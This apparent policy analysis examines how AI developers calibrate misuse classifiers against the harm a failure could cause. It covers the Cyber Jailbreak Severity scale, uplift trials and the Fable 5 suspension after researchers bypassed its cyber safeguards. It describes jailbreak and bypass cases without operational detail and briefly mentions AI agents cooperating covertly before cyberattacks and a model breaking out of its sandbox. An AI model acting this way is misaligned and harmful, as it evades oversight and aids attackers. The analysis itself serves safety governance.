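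Later work shows that companies have moved little from assessing capabilities to measuring risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that company policies still sorted risks into tiers by capability. It judged that risks become intolerable well before the highest tier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry and universities to work towards standard tiers, because companies used different schemes and their risks were hard to compare or add up.

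*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 10% for how well it states its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. That framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This provides a value for H in the formula but none for B. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and that they measure added risk against different baselines.

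### When attackers choose the input

All these formulas treat the miss rate as a fixed property of the classifier, but attackers look for ways to make the classifier fail. Suppose that the classifier in case B stops every known type of attack, but there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a technique that always works. If, in a year when that happens, half of all attempts use the technique, the expected miss rate is 0.5%, or five times the limit. Lowering the threshold may do little about this, because a good technique makes a dangerous request score about as low as a harmless one.

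N can change too. It rises when a working technique becomes public, and may fall when attackers give up. q is probably higher among the misses than among all attempts, because a classifier stops curious or careless people more easily than skilled and determined ones. A developer who estimated q from everyone who asks dangerous questions would then set the limit too loosely.

The engineers had the same difficulty with sabotage. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that a Canadian reactor proposal published in 1978 could not easily accommodate it, because the proposal was designed for equipment that breaks down. The proposal did guard against overconfidence. When calculating the frequency of accidents, an applicant had to assume that the special safety systems would be unavailable at least one time in 1,000, even if the estimates were lower. Under a similar rule for classifiers, a developer could not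 claim a miss rate below 0.1%, which is exactly the rate case B requires.

The FAA applies its figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards. It does not consider the one in a billion figure enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. A universal jailbreak is close to being such a failure, so by the aviation standard, a developer in case B would need a second barrier that the same technique does not defeat, even if the classifier had met its 0.1% limit in every test.

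## How can one tell how much damage a failure could do?

The harm budget depends on how likely a miss is to lead to harm and how large the loss would be. A classifier's score measures neither, so a developer has to estimate both by working out what a dangerous answer would let people do that they could not do before.

### The parts of blast radius

Blast radius has five parts: the uplift over existing tools, the number of tasks the failure unlocks, the number of people able to use it, the scale of the resulting harm, and whether anyone can stop or undo that harm. They come out very differently for three kinds of dangerous help:

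| | A known software flaw | A novel cyberattack | Help towards a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uplift** | Almost none, since ordinary scanners find the flaw | Large, if no other available tool finds it | Uncertain, since laboratory skill may be the real obstacle |
| **Tasks unlocked** | One | One, or many if the same technique works on other software | Matters only if it covers most of a long project |
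| **People able to use it** | Many, but they could attack already | Many, once a program does the work | Few, since they also need a laboratory and materials |
| **Scale of harm** | Systems whose owners haven't updated them | Possibly everyone who runs the software | Up to an epidemic |
| **Stopping or undoing it** | The repair already exists | The maker can repair the software, but nobody can take back stolen data | Nobody can recall a spreading disease |

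Several of these parts fit into one formula. If n people try something harmful, p₀ is their chance of success with existing tools, p₁ their chance with the model's help, and H the loss from each success, then

extra expected harm = n · (p₁ − p₀) · H

A model adds one expected success if it raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for 1,000 amateurs, or from 10% to 20% for ten experts. For the known flaw, the chance with the model (p₁) is almost the same as the chance without it (p₀), so the extra harm is close to zero however many people read the answer.

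The number of tasks a failure helps with matters most in long projects. An amateur who has a 60% chance of getting each of ten steps right has about a 0.6% chance of finishing. Perfect help with one step raises this only to about 1%, but help that raises every step to 90% brings it to about 35%. A cyberattack may need only one good answer, so a narrow failure can be serious in security and nearly harmless in biology.

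A developer can often close a gap in a classifier within days, but people will still have the answers they already saved. If those answers explain how to exploit a software flaw, the software's maker can make them useless by repairing the flaw, but no remedy works as fast for answers about biology.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, weeks after export controls on Fable 5 that CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes as unprecedented, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. The company wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for the risk from each one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) grades a jailbreak on four axes:

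| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
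| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes a week of expert prompting but produces work useful to a professional attacker would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports fifty flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

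The sum of the four scores places a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 25 times as serious as a CJS-2.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 and is not scored further. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak would earn points for ease and discoverability even if it only got the model to repeat textbook information.

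Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it. A single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, may be alarming enough by itself, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The developer may be unable to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may be more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

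The level also depends on the date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been severe in 2021 gets CJS-0 today for the same output, because it no longer provides any capability gain.

The axes cover three of the five parts of blast radius well. Capability gain measures uplift, breadth measures the number of tasks, and ease and discoverability together indicate how many people could use the jailbreak. The scale of harm appears only in the description of the top score for capability gain and as a possible reason for raising the level. Reversibility hardly appears, because "no near-term mitigation" refers to fixing the jailbreak, not undoing the damage. These omissions may be tolerable while the rating scale covers only cyberattacks. A version for biology would need to include both scale of harm and reversibility, because an epidemic differs from a data breach in how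 much harm it does and how much of that harm can be undone.

Adding up the scores can also give a modest jailbreak that everyone knows the same total as a powerful one that only a few specialists could find. The modest one probably does more damage now, but the powerful one's discoverability score would rise sharply as soon as someone published it.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

The draft is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly twenty years to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns against using the score the way organisations used CVSS scores. They used them to decide what to repair first, although those scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can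 reach it. The article cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

A similar problem could arise with jailbreaks, since the CJS axes estimate how easily someone could use a technique, not whether anyone does. AI developers can check for actual use more easily than most software makers can, because they can search their own logs for the technique.

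Resilient Cyber also objects that the score ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far worse on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot, so the company has good reason to make its own assessment. The objection matters less to a developer worried about misuse, because an attacker can open an account and connect the model to whatever tools the attack needs.

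The most serious criticism is that AI companies do the grading themselves. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that they listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the reported problems are and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. The rule against lowering a score limits one kind of leniency, but the initial scores are judgements too, and a zero for capability gain overrides everything else. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the behaviour that led to the export controls. On Anthropic's scale, that finding would put the capability gain at or near zero. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic has so much at stake that others should test it too.

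Other scales are in development. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has a scoring system at version 0.8 that covers AI vulnerabilities generally. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the OWASP project, favors moving the jailbreak scale there. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common industry scale would remove the need to translate between rival ones, but it would not by itself make the grading independent, because the Forum's members are the developers.

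### A severe jailbreak needs a capable model

A jailbreak can't make a model do more than it is capable of, so an attacker who removes every safeguard from a weak model still has only a weak assistant. A jailbreak of a highly capable model can also be trivial, if it unlocks only one harmless-looking task that other tools already perform.

The most that someone could gain by getting past all of Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers is roughly what a vetted Mythos 5.1 customer has, because the two models have the same weights and Mythos has looser safeguards.

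Capability thresholds are defined by what the model itself can do, regardless of its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies. Most of these policies emphasize numerical benchmarks less than xAI's and Magic's do.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It also has two tiers for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a similar pair, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process without people. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from start to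 finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one "critical capability level" for misuse in each of these subjects. A model reaches that level if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

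The lower biology thresholds mainly concern how many people could cause a known kind of disaster, while the higher ones concern worse disasters. A bypass of the biology classifier matters much less on a model below CB-1 than on one above CB-2, even if the same technique works equally well on both.

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for them can be hard to set and evaluate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Companies also change the definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) had three new versions between the end of April and early July 2026,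 and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies set the levels instead, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require certain safeguards, and the government would have to publish the scale within six months. So far, the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't compare it with the companies' own thresholds.

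### What uplift trials can measure

All of these gradings depend on uplift, and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers give one group the internet and another group the internet plus an AI model, then compare how well they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a trial, run in a real laboratory with 153 novices. The tasks stood in for the steps of working with a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant.

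The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a very large effect on the core set. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. From the combined results of the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered a novice's chances, left them unchanged, or more than doubled them.

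Trials that test only written plans have found larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon and graded the results. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. A language model can supply the knowledge needed for a good plan, but keeping cells alive also takes manual skill. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, a trial of written plans overstates the danger. It may be more accurate for someone who already has the skill and lacks only the knowledge, but novices can't represent that person in a trial.

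These trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which their developers had replaced several times by late 2026. A developer releasing a new model has to decide on safeguards before anyone could run such a trial on it.

Cyber capability is easier to test, because a model can attack a practice system and a program can check whether the attack worked. But keeping the tests hard enough is difficult, and once a model passes every test, the results give only a lower bound on its ability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) warned that security teams might have no clear way to predict what new models can do.

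A good test result also doesn't mean that a capability will lead to working attacks. Attackers may ignore a new capability because a stolen password is cheaper, for example. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives historical examples of capabilities that worried security researchers but never became practical threats. It recommends combining capability tests with an analysis of how attackers operate and what an attack would do.

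Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps in the evidence, which are largest in biology, where a failure could do the most damage. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among the Forum's member firms and biosafety specialists. The participants know a great deal about pathogens and laboratories, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks to check their estimates against.

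### A baseline that moves

Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with a model and what they could do without it, so it can shrink without any change in the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as an advanced cyber capability today may later become commonplace in defence. In testimony on AI and cybersecurity, it also described current frontier models' abilities as the continuation of a long trend rather than an unexpected jump. If the trend continues, freely available models will eventually do much of what only the most closely guarded models can do now.

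Developers don't agree on what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. The CJS scale uses the tools available on the day of the assessment, while OpenAI's 2025 framework uses those available in 2021 for its High threshold in biology.

Suppose an amateur's chance of completing some harmful project was 1% with the tools of 2021, is 4% with today's open-weight models, and would be 5% with a new guarded model. The new model's uplift is then one percentage point by the moving baseline and four by the fixed one. A government needs the fixed baseline to know how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021. The moving baseline is the right one for setting a classifier's threshold, because it shows how much harm the developer could prevent by blocking the request.

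The moving baseline includes only what attackers can actually get. An open-weight model counts in full, because anyone can run it without a classifier. A rival's guarded model counts only if attackers can get past its safeguards at a reasonable cost. FAR.AI tried to measure that cost for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If one model is cheap to jailbreak, a failure in any other model that is no more capable gives attackers less uplift.

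Knowledge of a software flaw also loses its value as people install the patch, but knowledge about a pathogen doesn't expire in the same way. A better open-weight model can reduce the uplift from a guarded model's answer about a pathogen to zero. The CJS approach would then treat a leak of that answer as trivial, even though the public would be in more danger than before.

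## Do developers set strictness by the cost of failure?

Anthropic is the best developer to test this on, because in six months of 2026 it released several models of different strength, explained how strictly it guarded each one, and later revised the settings. Broadly, it was stricter where a failure could do more harm. Fable 5 blocked biology most heavily, and Anthropic gave the possible catastrophe as its reason. But potential harm explains much less of the detail, since the strictness of Fable 5's classifiers also depended on a launch date, the crudeness of the first biology classifier and a dispute with the US government.

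### Four classes of cyber use

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the rules for its cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block all of it |
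| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Daily work for professionals, but harmful without authorisation | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Usually defensive | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
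| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, reading logs, studying malware | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow it, though some blocks will occur |

Developers can most easily justify strictness for prohibited uses. Missing a request for ransomware can do serious harm, while a false block does little because few defenders need ransomware. In high-risk dual use, both mistakes are serious. A tester whom a bank has hired to break into its network loses a day's work to a false block, and a thief who gets the same help may empty accounts. Anthropic blocks both because it can't yet tell them apart.

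The classes only loosely follow the size of the harm. The prohibited class includes both defacing a website and sabotaging a water supply. It also includes hiding from antivirus software, which Anthropic concedes defenders do regularly. An activity can be prohibited because it has little defensive benefit, is overtly criminal or contributes to very serious harm, so some prohibited activities are far less dangerous than others. A developer who set strictness purely by the expected harm from errors would want more than one threshold for this class.

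Anthropic does use uplift to set one boundary. It classes searching for a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find that flaw, and low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore move to a lower risk class as other models improve. Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable find and fix flaws that many models can find, since defenders gain more than attackers from learning about them.

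This rule comes closest to setting strictness by the cost of failure, but it will be hard for a classifier to apply. When the request arrives, nobody knows which flaws the model will find. Even after the model has found one, the classifier would have to determine whether other models could have found it.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic says low-risk requests are not very worrying, but it blocks a large fraction of them because some high-risk requests look just like them. The potential harm from missing a high-risk request justifies this safety margin.

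The margin also limits what a jailbreak can do. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it lets through any request that would normally score below 0.8, which may include requests for a working exploit. With a threshold of 0.3, it lets through only requests that would normally score below 0.6. Most of the blocked requests in that range may be routine work that the developer blocked just to be safe, so the attacker gains much less. But the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

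Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only reaches into the margin. It ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous task, and below universal ones. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

Anthropic has illustrated the width of the margin in diagrams without numbers. It said it accepted the extra false blocks to make the model's other abilities widely available. So it was comparing a strict classifier with a later or more limited release, as well as with a looser classifier.

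In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A developer that expects failures to be serious should do this. But a month is a short time to build a better classifier, while lowering a threshold takes almost no time.

### The biology block and its revision

On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

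Anthropic's evidence for the second reason came from a test on viruses used to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. But shell assembly, as Anthropic points out, is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is far from showing that the model could help make a weapon.

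In August, Anthropic added that US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Unlike the amateurs in most uplift studies, a state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so a model's answer is more likely to lead to a working weapon. But it also has its own experts, so the model may add less to what it could already do.

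The available measurements suggest a moderate uplift for experts. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, the biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of the models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The case for the block therefore rests more on the severity of the worst outcome than on a large measured uplift.

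Anthropic's formal capability thresholds didn't require such a broad block either. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, but not as having crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. It had used a much narrower classifier for earlier models at the same level. But with Mythos 5.1 it kept the wider restrictions on dual-use research introduced with Mythos 5, citing the model's advanced abilities in biology.

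The harm a failure could do can't explain everything that Fable 5 blocked, though. In one test, it blocked a school question about natural selection in giraffes. If such a question had a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, blocking it would make sense only if a miss did about a billion times as much harm as a false block. Anthropic never argued anything like that. It said that starting with a very broad classifier let people use Fable 5 while research on a better classifier continued, and that waiting would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Fable 5 blocked the giraffe question because Anthropic accepted a crude classifier in order to release the model in June.

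Anthropic released the better classifier on August 7, about two months after the launch. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

A change in the harm from failure can't explain the drop, because the model was still Fable 5 and a disaster would have been just as bad in August as in June. The drop could have come from a better classifier, a looser threshold or both. In the invented example with two bell curves, a better classifier produced a drop of about this size with no extra misses, while a looser threshold would have led to 18 times as many misses.

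Anthropic's description suggests mainly that the classifier improved, but the company says the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful material and dual-use research, so it may miss some cases that the old version caught.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. By then, blocked requests went to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, so users lost a little less from each false block. The harm a failure could do is a better explanation for these blocks than a crude classifier. A vaccine researcher and a weapons designer may need to grow the same pathogen and may ask for help in the same words, so retraining can't separate them. Anthropic chose to block both and plans to give researchers access through verification programmes.

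### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government also made a much blunter decision about strictness on June 12, three days after the launch, when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the order required it to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

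The Amazon researchers whose report prompted the order had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that distinguish the Mythos class.

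If that is right, the uplift was close to zero, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the government, whose order had taken the old safeguards out of service. But the researchers were judging the safeguards as a whole, so their view doesn't settle how much help the bypass gave.

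The government gave little public explanation. The order cited national security. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In the post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he gave the aims as agreement across the government and American leadership in AI. Neither aim concerns how much damage the bypass could have done.

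On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single filter that CAISI had reviewed beforehand and that targets one technique.

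The settlement probably involved more than the filter. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. This suggests the dispute was partly about who should oversee the release of such models.

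### Did the response match the severity?

On June 12 the government could not have been sure how serious the bypass was. It knew that researchers had got past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable hacking model within days of its release. A pause can be reasonable in that position, even if the bypass later turns out to be trivial. Let r be the probability that the bypass is serious, D the expected damage per day if it is, and L the loss from a day without the model. Pausing for a day is worthwhile if

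r · D > L

Suppose, with invented figures, that D is $1 billion and L is $20 million. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious bypass is above 2%, and an official who had just read Amazon's report might well have put it higher. But r should have fallen sharply once tests showed that much weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's account doesn't date those results, so it is hard to say how many of the 18 days were avoidable. A suspension of a few days would be much easier to defend than one that lasted until a new classifier was ready.

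The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use. They didn't need to get past Fable's classifiers, because Mythos already had fewer safeguards.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's own bounty programme had found none in over 1,000 hours, and at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered one. Still, a universal jailbreak would be far more serious than Amazon's technique, which produced work that other models could already do. A government that went by severity should have worried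 more about the British result, but the controls followed Amazon's report.

The classifier that ended the suspension is just as hard to justify by the harm it prevents. It stops the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that is too general to help an attacker. If the technique gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, blocking it prevents almost no harm, and even a small burden on programmers outweighs that benefit.

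The fallback makes this worse because requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An attacker still gets the answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request.

Anthropic's own tests therefore support Katie Moussouris's objection that the new classifier slows defenders down and hardly hinders attackers. The best argument for the classifier is that it restored access to Fable 5 for everyone who used the model for something else. That is a sensible reason for Anthropic to accept more false blocks, but it means Anthropic accepted them to avoid a government ban rather than a cyberattack.

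Anthropic has since proposed matching its response to a jailbreak's severity. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Under this system, a bypass like Amazon's would be a low priority.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

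If strictness followed capability alone, each stronger model would block more than the last. Anthropic's releases between June and November went the other way:

| Model | Working exploits for Firefox flaws, safeguards off | How often the classifiers block | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 88.4% | Under 5% of sessions at launch | A much larger safety margin than on any earlier model |
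| Opus 5 (July) | 52.4% | Less than Fable 5 on defensive coding | Looser safeguards on a less capable model |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 98.0% | Less than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 on defensive coding | Allows searches for flaws in source code |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Higher than 5.1 on other cyber tests | About 55% less than Fable 5.1 | Fewer blocks with equally robust safeguards, according to Anthropic |

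The exploit scores come from a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A model gets known crashes in an old version of Firefox and has to turn them into attacks that work without the browser's outer layers of protection. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131.

Opus 5 fits the principle well. It is much worse at building exploits than the Fable models, so a miss should do less harm, and Anthropic guards it less strictly.

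Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because of the model's greater cyber capability, yet Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did. Anthropic is probably comparing it with Opus 5, which it mentions in the sentence before the quoted one. If so, the greater harm a failure could cause explains why Fable 5.1 blocks more than Opus 5, and better classifiers help explain why it blocks less than Fable 5.

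Some of the reduction came from a change in Anthropic's rule on what to block, rather than from a new threshold or a better classifier. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does, but still blocks searches in compiled programs. Source code searches that Fable 5 would have correctly blocked under the old rule now count as harmless.

The uplift figures partly support this change. In another of Anthropic's tests, models try to find new flaws in open-source software and then exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. So Mythos 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but considerably better at exploiting them. A developer who wanted to block only what added danger would let Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not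 write exploits, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. Anthropic had itself made Opus 5 available with source code searches allowed, so it was measuring uplift against a baseline it had helped to raise. And the argument that defenders have the source code while attackers don't fails for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

Fable 5.2 is harder to reconcile with the rule. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on the same test. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. Under the July rules, the public model should not be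 able to look for these flaws. If Fable 5.2 still lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, Anthropic has either abandoned that rule or decided that the benefit to defenders outweighs the help to attackers.

The number of blocks nevertheless fell again. In early testing across the Claude app, its coding tool and its tool for office work, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec. If nearly all the blocks concern these two subjects, an overall fall of 55% means that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

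Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, Anthropic reduced false blocks by improving the classifier rather than loosening its threshold. Improving the classifier is the best way to reduce false blocks on a model whose misses have become more dangerous. Confirming Anthropic's claim would require comparing both versions' miss rates on the same attacks.

The new classifier of July 1 is the clearest case of the opposite tradeoff. Anthropic trained a new classifier, but the effect for users resembled a lower threshold for one kind of coding request, with fewer misses and more false blocks. The wide margin at Fable 5's launch was the same tradeoff on a larger scale.

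Opus 5.5 is another test of the principle. According to Anthropic, with its safeguards off it scored 81.3% on rediscovering vulnerabilities and 67.6% on a set of simulated cyber scenarios, against 78.3% and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's twin. Anthropic had said that Fable 5.1's margin was wide because of its greater cyber capability. By that reasoning, Opus 5.5's higher scores on these two tests mean its margin should be at least as wide.

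### Capability levels and target miss rates at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind require further safeguards when a model reaches set levels of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the High level needs them before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse.

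Steps like these are easier to administer than a sliding scale, and they make safeguards depend on how much harm a failure could cause. But they give little guidance on how strict a classifier should be within a level. A model that has barely reached High and one that is close to Critical could differ greatly in uplift and still be subject to the same formal requirement.

Anthropic also has levels, but has been stricter than they require. It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber capability, where a model still depends on people to carry out large operations. It added further blocks to the public version anyway, because the model had strong test results and was getting closer to the higher tier. It did much the same in biology. In practice, Anthropic tightens its safeguards gradually as the estimated danger rises, rather than only when a model crosses a written threshold.

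Google's researchers have come close to publishing how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm. For their cyber probes on Gemini, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. These weights could suit a developer who considers misses very harmful, if attacks are rare and the weights apply to error rates. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, one additional miss raises the miss rate about 100,000 times as much as one additional false alarm raises the false-alarm rate. Under the weights, each missed attack would then count about 10,000 times as much as each false alarm. A higher or lower share of attacks would change that ratio.

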